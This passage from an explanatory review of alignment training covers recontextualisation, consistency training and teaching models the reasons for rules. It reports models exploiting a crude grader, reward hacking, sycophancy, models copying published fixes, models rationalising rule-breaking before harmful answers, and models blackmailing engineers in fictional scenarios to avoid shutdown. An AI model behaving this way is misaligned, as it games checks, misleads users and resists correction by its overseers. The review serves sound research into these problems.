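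In a test where models could please a crude grader, a general instruction to exploit the scoring protected against cheating better than one that named the exact trick, so developers may not have to predict every form of cheating. But the order of the instructions is essential, because asking for misbehaviour while the model wrote its answers and removing the request before the update strongly encouraged cheating, even when the labels were perfect. Recontextualisation also made some models slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because they had learned from answers that ignored the prompt.

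### Consistency training

Developers can also train a model to agree with itself, without labelling any answer good or bad. In one version of this consistency training, the model answers a neutral question and then learns to give the same answer when the user has suggested a wrong one. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They counted how often the misbehaviour became rarer:

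| Behaviour | Training runs | Share in which it became rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading pattern | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

Sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, usually became more common, so a method that penalises nothing can still backfire. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency strengthens habits that are already stable. Their sycophantic models nearly always used the same pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. In a comparison of two models' answers, reward hacking varied about ten times as much by their measure.

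The choice of answers also seems to matter. When Africa and Mani trained models on their own most likely answers, with no scoring or selection, reward hacking still fell and sycophancy did not rise. The risk is probably smaller for most developers than the table suggests. Consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 percentage points in Llama models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, but had almost no average effect in versions that had.

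### Teaching the reasons for rules

A child who understands why a rule exists might follow it when nobody is watching. In the 2015 peeking experiment, telling children that honesty was the right thing to do reduced lying, but only when they were not also threatened with getting into trouble. Some developers now hope that explaining the reasons for rules will help models apply them in situations that training did not cover.

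Anthropic has worked on teaching models the right behaviour since its tests of Claude 4 and other companies' models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. It also said it was exploring training methods to teach models why its principles matter, though this statement is not evidence that such training works.

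According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), early versions of the MiMo model sometimes looked up the published fix and copied it when asked to repair software. Its developers collected such cases and had the model examine its faulty reasoning, revise that step and continue from the bug report. They added these corrections to an intermediate stage of training and report that the model's alignment improved. They also screened and audited the tasks, so good behaviour in the finished model would not show how much the corrections contributed.

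None of this separates the effect of reasons from the effect of more good examples. A fair test would teach two copies of a model the same rules with equally many examples, explain the reasons for the rules to only one copy, and then reward both for breaking them. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for breaking rules they had learned, and the models usually argued that the rules did not apply before giving a harmful answer. Learning the reasons might make a model less likely to act on such arguments, or it might help the model write better ones.
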